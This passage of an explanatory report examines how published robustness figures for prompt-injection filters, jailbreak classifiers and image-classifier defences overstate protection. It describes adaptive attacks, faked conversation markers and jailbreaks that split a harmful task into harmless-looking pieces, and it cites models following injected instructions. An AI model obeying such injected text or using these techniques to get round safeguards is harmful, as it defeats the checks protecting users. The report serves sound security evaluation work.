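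Details such as a filter's version number can matter a lot. In the model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the page that describes the published model, Meta compares two versions of its filter on a private set of jailbreaks, with each allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts by mistake. The first version caught 21.2% of the jailbreaks and the second caught 97.5%. A figure for "Prompt Guard" with no version number could refer to either.

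The threshold and the test matter just as much, so the following results for Protect AI's filters may all be correct. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* gives a detection rate of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets the filter hadn't trained on. Meta's card gives 22.2% for a Protect AI filter in AgentDojo, when the filter is allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by at most 3%. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, the filter halved the success rate of the static attack but did little against the search attack.

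Protect AI doesn't state how often its filter flags harmless prompts, but the card contains enough to work it out. Let $q$ be the share of injections among the test prompts, $r = 0.9974$ the share of injections that the filter caught, and $P = 0.9159$ its precision, the share of flagged prompts that really were injections. The filter's accuracy was 95.25%, so missed injections and false alarms together make up 4.75% of the prompts:

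$$q(1-r) + q\,r\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right) = 0.0475 .$$

This gives $q \approx 0.504$, and the share of harmless prompts that the filter flagged is

$$\frac{q\,r\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)}{1-q} \approx 9.3\% .$$

If the errors are independent, an agent that must read five harmless documents for a task would then have at least one blocked about 39% of the time. This helps explain why the agent that Nasr and colleagues tested completed only about half as many tasks with the filter as without it. A developer who saw only the 99.74% figure would have had no warning of this drop in completed tasks.

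### How titles and abstracts undo the limitations section

The fuller description of Gatehouse is too long for most abstracts, and many people read only the abstract. A confident abstract can therefore leave them unaware of a defence's limitations, even if the limitations section is honest and every sentence in the paper is true.

Circuit Breakers is one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) says in its abstract that the defence prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". "Unseen" presumably meant attacks that the model hadn't met in training, but a reader could easily take it to include attacks that nobody had invented yet. The reinforcement-learning attack later succeeded on every request.

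The word "adaptive" causes similar trouble. According to the abstract of *DataSentinel* (2025), the method effectively detects "both existing and adaptive" injections. Its designers tested it with GCG and some hand-made adaptive attacks, and it detected almost all of them, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. An abstract that uses the word should also state how many attempts the attacker had.

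Gatehouse's developers could fit the essentials into one sentence: "Gatehouse blocks 98% of a public set of injections, but an automated attacker with 600 attempts defeats it in 64% of cases." If there is room for only one figure, the second is more useful because it describes the strongest attack. If no attack worked, it is still accurate to say only that the authors failed to break the defence with a given amount of effort.

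Titles are harder to correct, because other people's citations repeat them for years. "Meta SecAlign: A Secure Foundation LLM Against Prompt Injection Attacks" calls the model secure, but its designers later acknowledged in the text that strong adaptive attacks defeat it. "StruQ: Defending Against Prompt Injection with Structured Queries", an earlier paper by some of the same people, presents a defence that failed just as badly, but its title needs no correction because it names only the problem and the method.

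### Code repositories and model cards

Many people who use a defence never read the paper. Protect AI's filter had 228,378 downloads in one month of 2025. Automated systems may download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of people, but it is probably far more than the number who read about how the company tested the filter.

Some users don't choose the defence themselves. Mozilla AI maintains a software library that gives developers a common way to run filters from different makers. According to its documentation page *InjecGuard*, a developer who asks for the older filter InjecGuard gets its successor, PIGuard, by default. The maintainers describe PIGuard as a "drop-in upgrade". The page links to PIGuard's model card, which may be the only description of the filter the developer ever sees.

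Owners can also edit a model card or a README file, the introductory page of a code repository, at any time, whereas a conference paper usually doesn't change after publication. Model cards and READMEs are therefore the natural place to report that a stronger attack has lowered the original robustness figure.

Nasr and colleagues released their results in October 2025. Months later, the public pages for five of the twelve defences didn't mention them:

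| Defence | Page and date | Main figure on the page | Weakness stated on the page | Attack success rate in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Model card, April 2026 | 97.5% of jailbreaks caught | Attackers may design attacks to get past it; no figure | 94% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Model card, January 2026 | 1.9% attack success on AgentDojo | None | 96% |
| Protect AI | Model card, March 2026 | 99.74% of injections caught | Misses jailbreaks and prompts not in English | 90% |
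| PIGuard | Model card, July 2026 | 30.8% better than the best earlier filter | None | 71% |
| StruQ | Project page, April 2026 | Under 2% attack success without optimisation | Optimised attacks succeed less often, but still succeed | 100% |

The pages would mislead readers in quite different ways. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that use optimisation from those that don't, and claims a success rate below 2% only for attacks that don't. For attacks that do, it says the defence "significantly reduces" success. A careful reader wouldn't have expected the defence to stop a determined attacker, but probably wouldn't have expected it to fail every time either.

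Meta also describes the filter as a detector of "explicit, known attack patterns" and warns in its list of limitations that people "may develop" attacks to get past it, which they had done by April 2026. In the card for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta said more bluntly that the filter was "not immune to adaptive attacks", and explained that anyone could use the published model to design them.

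Even Meta's figures for simpler attacks are hard to use. In the card, Meta reports that the second version of Prompt Guard scored 81.2% on AgentDojo, with a 3% loss in usefulness. The score appears to be the share of attacks the filter prevented, but Meta labels it with an undefined abbreviation. In the static AgentDojo test that Nasr and colleagues ran, Prompt Guard prevented only about one attack in eight. The two tests may have used different thresholds, agents or injections, but readers can't check this from the card because Meta gives none of these details for its AgentDojo result.

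Meta-SecAlign's designers corrected their paper, but not the page from which people download the model. In January 2026, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues still described the model on that page, *Meta-SecAlign-70B*, as "robust against prompt injection attacks" and "ready for commercial usage". In August 2026, the card for the smaller version, *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, also included both phrases.

The card for the larger model does include results for "adaptive" attacks, which succeeded in 0.5% of cases on one benchmark and 6.4% on another. The card doesn't explain what these attacks were, but Chen and colleagues do in a note they added to the code repository on 28 October 2025. The attacker fakes an exchange with the model by imitating the markers that separate parts of a conversation. When Yin and colleagues tried an attack of this type, it did worse than a set of static attacks. Chen and colleagues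 also announce in the note that the repository now counts a case as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it, which is a real improvement. But a developer who reads only the card would conclude that Meta-SecAlign had withstood adaptive attack.

The model card for *PIGuard* (from the account leolee99) shows that maintainers do edit these pages when they have to. It opens with a news item about the filter's name change from InjecGuard, which a licensing problem forced, but it has no section on limitations.

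Mozilla AI already uses a better format for the numbers. Its page for Meta's filter, *Prompt Guard*, has a table of benchmark results with columns for the dataset version, the threshold, the software that ran the test, the source of the figure, and contamination, which normally means that the test examples may have been in the filter's training data. Most of the confusion over Protect AI's and Meta's numbers would disappear if both companies filled in such a table. It would also need columns for the strongest attack and the attacker's budget.

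### Warnings built into the code

Developers can skip a paper or a model card, but they have to run a program to use it, so checks built into the program are harder to miss. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), their standard set of attacks on image classifiers. While the attacks run, the program checks for signs that the standard version may be unsuitable for the model or too weak to measure its robustness. The repository links to a document about these checks.

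AutoAttack warns users when it detects that a defence may make its standard evaluation unreliable. Without that warning, a researcher could run it on a defence that behaves at random, get a misleadingly high robustness figure and publish it in good faith. The repository offers a version that averages over the randomness, but she would have to know that she needed it. A paper that reports an AutoAttack figure should therefore also report any warnings and how the researchers responded to them. The absence of warnings proves little, since the program can detect only the problems its designers thought of.

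Developers of defences could make a filter print a notice when a program first loads it, giving the date of the last test and the highest known attack success rate. If developers who use the filter already have to declare their agent's tools, it could also warn them when the agent has access to payments. People learn to ignore messages that appear every time, so it would be better to show these only when something has changed.

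### Three objections

Some researchers will object that they can't maintain a web page indefinitely. Students graduate, companies drop products, and editing a README doesn't help anyone get promoted. For example, by March 2026 nobody had changed the README for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* for over a year, according to its file list.

However, most maintainers would seldom have anything to add. For every ten papers that proposed a defence, Carlini and colleagues found only one that retested earlier defences. A page that lists no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence still works, since perhaps nobody has tried to break it. A date and a description of the strongest attack tested let readers judge this for themselves, and neither needs updating.

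Maintainers who want to stop updating results can say so in the repository. Croce and Hein listed AutoAttack's results on dozens of published models in their repository, and for about a year they updated the list alongside RobustBench's leaderboards. In 2021, they added a sentence to each of the main tables saying that it was no longer maintained and telling readers to use RobustBench instead.

A more serious worry is that candid authors lose out in peer review. A reviewer may prefer a paper that reports 2% attack success to one that reports 64%, even if the 2% comes from testing only a static attack. The table in AutoAttack's repository shows how misleading such a comparison can be. For 42 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, it lists the originally reported robust accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack. The two figures agreed to within a tenth of a percentage point for 13 models,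 but the reported figure was more than ten points too high for nine. The model with the highest reported accuracy, 71.22%, had an accuracy of 1.35% under AutoAttack.

Some of these gaps have innocent causes, because the original authors may have used fewer images or a different copy of the model. But a reviewer who ranked the defences by the results their papers reported would have put one of the weakest first. Authors can protect themselves by running the same strong attack on their own defence and the rival one and reporting both results, as the checklist's rule about earlier work in effect requires. Admitting a defence's limits doesn't always lead to rejection. StruQ claimed only to reduce the success of optimised attacks and still appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, though one accepted paper doesn't show how many others reviewers rejected for similar admissions.

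A list of known failures might show attackers where to look, but how much it helps depends on whether they can already test the filter in private. Anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or Protect AI's filter and privately test millions of inputs, so a sentence about their weaknesses would save an attacker a few hours at most. When a filter runs only on the company's own servers, as Google's Model Armor does, the operator can see attackers' experiments. A precise hint could replace many of the attempts that might have led the operator to detect them. The owner of such a filter therefore has a reason to describe failures only in general terms, but no similar reason to leave out the attack success rate or the date of the test.

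## How do AI companies qualify the robustness figures they publish?

Large AI companies run most of their safeguards on their own servers, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to say about them. Much of this information appears in system cards, the documents companies release with new models to explain their testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish similar documents, but some say far more than others about the attacks behind their figures.

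### What the companies report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes several attackers. One is a language model without safety training that simulates a human red-teamer. It can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, is told when a filter blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic check determines whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files on a test machine. Anthropic also hired outside firms, including Trajectory Labs, whose red-teamers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests.

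OpenAI used to rely more on old attacks. It tested GPT-5.2 against "known" prompt injections and a public collection of jailbreaks, from which it had removed the examples that all its models handled safely. This makes the test harder, which helps in comparing models, but the score is no longer a success rate for the whole collection. OpenAI disclosed that one version of GPT-5.2 scored worse than its predecessor, partly because of a real regression.

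According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's newest models had reached the ceiling of the common robustness tests by July 2026, and the company had trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. When the attacker's instructions were hidden in material the model read, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find and repair weaknesses before release, so these figures may overstate how well the model would resist an attacker that OpenAI hadn't prepared for.

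OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI is open about the remaining failures, roughly one request in twelve. But it doesn't say alongside the figure how many attempts the attacker had or whether the attacks were new. In the system card, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing.

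Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports internal safety scores only as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. Without the starting point, a two-point improvement could mean that failures fell from 40% to 38% or from 2% to zero. Google states that these scores come from automated tests, not red-teaming. Google DeepMind publishes fuller results in separate safety reports, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with prompt injections.

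All three companies have since released newer models, but these documents show how differently they qualify their figures:

| Model and result | Attacker | Effort reported | Tester | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: no working exploit from the model alone | People who adapted their requests | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Trajectory Labs | On |
| Fable 5.1: useful answers to 2 of 200 risky queries | A trained automated attacker | Not given with the figure | Gray Swan | On |
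| Fable 5.1: 0.1% and 1.0% injection success | 1,804 existing injections | 1 and 15 attempts | Gray Swan | General filters on, injection filters off |
| GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% of requests refused | OpenAI's own jailbreak tests | Not given with the figure | OpenAI | Not given with the figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% direct and 3.77% indirect injection success | GPT-Red | Not given with the figure | OpenAI | Not given with the figure |
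| Gemini 3.1 Pro: change from an earlier model | Automated tests, no red-teaming | Not given with the scores | Google DeepMind | Not given with the scores |

The last column can matter a lot. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the company's programming interface and 99.53% in the Claude app, which adds written safety instructions. The instructions cut failures by a factor of eleven, and a business that uses the model through the programming interface doesn't get them automatically.

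### One attempt and two hundred

In February 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by task type, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

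A customer needs both numbers because they measure different risks. The 17.8% is the risk when an agent meets one malicious page an attacker has left for anyone to find. The 78.6% is the share of test scenarios that a persistent attacker eventually broke, which matters more to a company whose agent reads an inbox that anyone can write to. That second rate stays below 100%, as in CAISI's tests, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

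The two figures for 200 attempts also match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected three more of them, which is weak evidence for how much they would help elsewhere. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so a customer who uses it only for coding could ignore the screen-control figures. But a customer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a screen.

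Journalists easily lose these distinctions. VentureBeat reports attack success rates for the earlier Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, and says they apply to coding. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the same three numbers to a Gray Swan benchmark and applies them to the model as a whole.

The word "attempts" can also suggest a stronger attack than the one tested. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports injection success rates of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. These were repeated tries of a static attack. Gray Swan had selected 1,804 injections from earlier public competitions that worked on many models, and none were written for Fable 5.1.

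Anthropic explains that the benchmark leaves out models that people attacked in the competitions, because those models usually do worse on injections tailored to them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that every model in the chart faces attacks designed for other models.

The headline figure rests on little data. Fable 5.1 failed in five of the 7,124 published runs, or 0.07%. In 23% of the runs, a filter passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Customers get the same substitution, so Anthropic was right to include it. Fifteen times 0.07% is 1.05%, almost exactly the reported rate for fifteen attempts, as one would expect if the attacker did not learn from earlier attempts. Most of the successful attacks were in tasks where the model controls a screen. The success rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1% for those tasks and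 0.3% for coding.

A harder benchmark can raise a model's attack success rate even if the model stays the same. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, its rate was 2.0% after fifteen attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate in the September system card is 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to Gray Swan's test. Anthropic explains the change and prints the new number, but a customer still relying on the July figure would have a rate less than half the current one.

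### Regressions and where companies put them

Anthropic says in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies these as instructions in text that users paste into the conversation themselves. An employee who copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a reply could therefore be at greater risk than before, and the reported tests evidently didn't measure this.

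Anthropic put the exception in the summary, where most readers will see it. Its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also covers pasted text and reaches people who never open a system card.

In June, Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The card's summary said that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, points out that the card also contains evidence of weaker protection against injections. The researchers call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed, and note that OpenAI's documentation shows similar regressions in GPT-5.5. Both of Anthropic's results can be correct, since they come from different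 tests, but the summary included only the favourable one.

### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that none showed the model producing a working attack on its own. In one, the model found and repaired a vulnerability, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the red-teamers split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these ten ended with a working exploit, but a less capable model supplied the decisive steps.

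Anthropic's reading is reasonable, because if the weaker model could have achieved about as much without help, as Anthropic expects, then Fable 5.1 added little danger. But an attacker doesn't care which model wrote which part, and counting the sessions that ended with a working exploit gives four instead of zero. Anthropic published the details, so readers can choose the count that suits their purpose.

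The result also depends on what the company forbids. Unlike Fable 5, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Getting this help would have counted as a successful jailbreak in June but not in September, so the number of jailbreaks can fall even if the filters are no stronger.

### Two safeguards and their later history

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a pair of filters, one that screens what the user writes and one that screens what the model answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In early 2025, the company reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a single method that gets the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in a set.

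The prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computation, so Anthropic built a lighter version. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the filters reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for about a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

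Both claims were accurate, but they concern different versions of the classifiers, and the public challenge attracted a different group of people. Still, "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" had sounded like a property of the method, and a similar amount of effort produced a universal jailbreak of the later version. In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer generation of the classifiers more cautiously, saying that 1,700 hours of red-teaming had turned up one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak so far.

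Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that pass risky questions to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had tuned the safeguards to be cautious, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreak, but CyberScoop noted that the company hadn't said in the announcement whether they had found partial ones.

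SC Media, citing the system card, reports that a public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular task. Anthropic described those tasks as simpler and more "dual-use", meaning that the same work can serve attackers and defenders. The attempts averaged about one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations or automated. A thousand hours of careful expert work might have had a different result.

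A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Yet before the end of June, a jailbreak technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

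That figure is very high because it covers only one known technique, which the classifier's designers knew about when they built it. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

In August, Anthropic loosened the safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The safeguards still refuse risky work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). After a change this large, robustness figures from the launch no longer describe the product unless somebody repeats the tests.

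By September, the main claim had changed as well. Anthropic now grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. It says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and still none for Fable 5. The technique behind the export controls was evidently not critical on this scale. The grading is more informative than a yes or no, but "no critical jailbreak" is a weaker claim than "no jailbreak", and a reader has to know the scale to see how much weaker. The opening of Anthropic's November launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the safeguards only as "strong".

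### How much effort outside testers need

Government testers report effort more directly than most companies do. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

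This is good progress, but the barrier is still low. At $200 an hour, for example, seven hours of a specialist's time costs $1,400. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, though few people have the skill to find one. The institute also found that protection varied widely across companies and kinds of misuse, so the fortyfold increase doesn't describe the whole industry.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated attackers to try four families of jailbreak on three newer models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted almost all static disguises, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

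Outside testers increasingly work under the companies' conditions. Anthropic now requires them to keep its blocking filters on because it considers access to the unprotected model too dangerous as its models become more capable. The results reflect the product more accurately, but outsiders can't measure how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the filters. Anthropic says in the system card that rivals' models in Gray Swan's comparison ran as their makers offer them to the public, which may or may not have included extra protection. This makes it harder to interpret those models' failure rates, most of which were between 24% and 53% after fifteen attempts.

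### Companies that say the problem is unsolved

The companies don't claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 system card that it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. Anthropic also measured a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

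These admissions are honest, but customers can do little with them on their own, because a general warning that no system is perfect applies equally to a filter that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten thousand. Readers may also overlook the warning when they see more exciting numbers. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's headline suggested that the model may have solved the problem in browsers. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and a stronger attacker could raise that rate further.

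Even a small success rate matters because an attacker can send one malicious email to many inboxes. Anthropic therefore adds two more layers of protection in its own products, one that inspects material before the model acts on it and one that blocks dangerous actions. Gray Swan's benchmark leaves both out, so it probably understates the protection that users of those products have. Its results are closer to the protection a business gets if it connects the model to its own tools and adds no safeguards.

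### The case for withholding details

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a precise description of a filter can spare attackers experiments that the operator might notice. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying it hid one of the model's safeguards because people can probe a visible one. The company later called this "the wrong tradeoff". Competition is another reason to withhold details, since a rival could save months of work by reading how a company trained its filters.

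Some omissions have no such excuse. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi reviews earlier system cards and complains that Google described tests but withheld the results, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same.

Outsiders can't check a robustness figure unless the company describes the attack it used. If OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of jailbreak requests, an outsider who measures 70% can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake, used easier attacks or allowed fewer attempts, so they don't know whether the two results conflict. Companies can describe their attacks without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic's description of its 400-call attacker explains what the attacker sees, how long it may continue and what counts as success, but includes none of the inputs that worked.

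When the details really are dangerous, a company can show them to an outside tester who then publishes a judgement. This works best if the tester is independent, but Trajectory Labs was working under contract, and Anthropic made the final decision about which of the lab's findings counted. A company can also mark what it has removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

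### What the law requires

Anthropic says it designed its compliance framework to meet rules including a California law and a European code of practice. Neither specifies how hard a company should attack its own safeguards when testing them.

The Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, if they explain in general terms what they removed and why. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

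SB 53 does not mention attack strength, so a developer can comply without reporting the number of attempts, the hours of red-teaming or whether the attacks were adaptive. The law also covers only disasters, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. An inflated claim about how well an office assistant resists prompt injection would usually fall outside it.

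From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will place similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't mention attack strength either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and must test whether people could get around them. But the code doesn't define "enough" or set a number of attempts or hours. Companies send the detailed report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so the regulator could know which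 attack a figure is based on when customers don't.

US consumer-protection law may be the most relevant law for an ordinary product claim, although it does not mention AI attacks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it. The claim "Blocks 99% of attacks" could therefore be deceptive, even if the percentage is correct, if customers would take it to cover new attacks and the company had tested only old ones.

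The FTC has already applied this reasoning to a similar accuracy claim. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Workado had trained the detector mainly on academic writing, and on general text it was right only 53% of the time.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law (CBS News, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean that either company has broken the law. But it could give the commission internal test results, which customers don't have, to compare with the published claims.

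## What do authors do when a stronger attack lowers their number?

Regulators rarely look at academic defences, so other researchers have to find the inflated robustness figures. They attack a published defence and report a lower number, and its authors then decide how to respond. Two disputes about image classifiers in 2024 ended quite differently, and in one of them the attackers had also made a serious mistake.

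### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The best defences for image classifiers use adversarial training, which is slow. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* to have matched these defences without adversarial training. They reported a robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the usual perturbation bound of 8/255, of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred labels. The CIFAR-10 figure was comparable with those of the top three models on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 figure was five points better than that of the best specialised method.

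Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a classifier that takes as input several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Most networks give an answer only at the last layer, but in this one many intermediate layers also vote on the label. They had noticed that a change designed to fool the whole network often fails to fool its intermediate layers.

They combine the votes with a rule called CrossMax. If layer $i$ gives label $j$ the score $z_{ij}$, the rule computes

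$$z'_{ij} = z_{ij} - \max_k z_{ik}, \qquad z''_{ij} = z'_{ij} - \max_l z'_{lj},$$

and then takes a middle-ranking value of $z''_{ij}$ over the layers, such as the median, as the final score for label $j$. The two subtractions keep any one layer or label from dominating, and the median ignores extreme votes.

The same features make the model hard to attack with gradients, whether or not it is robust. A median depends on only one or two of the votes, so the gradient does not show an attacker how to change the others. The noise also changes the gradient on every run.

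There was other persuasive evidence for the defence. The changes an attacker makes to a picture to fool an ordinary classifier usually look like noise. With this defence, they looked like the object the attacker wanted the classifier to report, which researchers often take as a sign that a model has learned to recognise images roughly as people do.

Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr retested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024). They concluded that it masked its gradients and reported that a better attack reduced its robust accuracy to almost zero. The original evaluation had also passed Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-weakness check only 60% of the time, below the required 95%.

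### A one-minute test of CrossMax

Keller Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, tested the voting rule separately. He trained ten ordinary classifiers and combined them in two ways, once with CrossMax and once as a standard ensemble. He then ran PGD against each combination and tried the resulting pictures on both:

| Pictures designed to fool | Accuracy of CrossMax | Accuracy of the standard ensemble |
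|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| The standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The last column of the top row shows that the standard ensemble, which has no defence, also withstood the pictures designed for CrossMax. Those pictures must have been weak, because CrossMax had given PGD a poor gradient to follow, so the top row is not evidence that CrossMax succeeded. Pictures designed for the undefended ensemble fooled the same ten classifiers however Jordan combined their votes.

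Training the classifiers and running both attacks took about a minute. Anyone proposing a new way to combine models could afford this test.

The 77.8% figure came from Jordan, not from Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who proposed the defence. According to Jordan, they had reported only about 17% for this kind of ensemble, probably because they used a stronger attack than PGD. His test also leaves out the defence's multiple resolutions and intermediate layers, so it shows that CrossMax can mask gradients but doesn't measure how robust the full defence is.

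### The bug in the attack

Fort tried to reproduce the November result before the NeurIPS conference in December. His own version of the attack, which tracked how far each picture had moved from the original, gave different results. He then read the attackers' code, which was in a private repository, and found the mistake that explained the difference. He describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

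The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round improved on the picture from the one before. Within a round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255 per pixel value. But it measured the change from the picture at the start of that round, not from the original photograph. If $x_0$ is the original and $\delta_n$ the change made in round $n$, then

$$x_n = x_{n-1} + \delta_n, \qquad \lVert \delta_n \rVert_\infty \le \frac{8}{255} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert x_n - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \frac{8n}{255}.$$

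The total change could therefore grow with every round. Fort measured 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255. The code should have brought each picture back to within 8/255 of $x_0$ before the next round.

From the sixteenth round on, the attack could change each pixel by more than half its full range. That is enough to turn any photograph plain grey, so success at that size is not evidence for or against the defence. Even at a smaller change of 83/255, Fort's example picture is visibly covered in noise.

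Jie Zhang confirmed the mistake to Fort by email on 10 December. Two days later, Tramèr acknowledged it publicly and apologised. He thought the main conclusion would still hold, because an attack of the kind Jordan used had already shown severe gradient masking. He estimated that the true robust accuracy was at most about 15%.

Fort was right that the altered pictures exceeded the size bound. The attackers published a corrected paper in February 2025, with a notice at the beginning that described the bug and thanked Fort for finding it. The attack now stays within the bound, and it reduces robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The attackers also began checking their altered pictures with a separate script.

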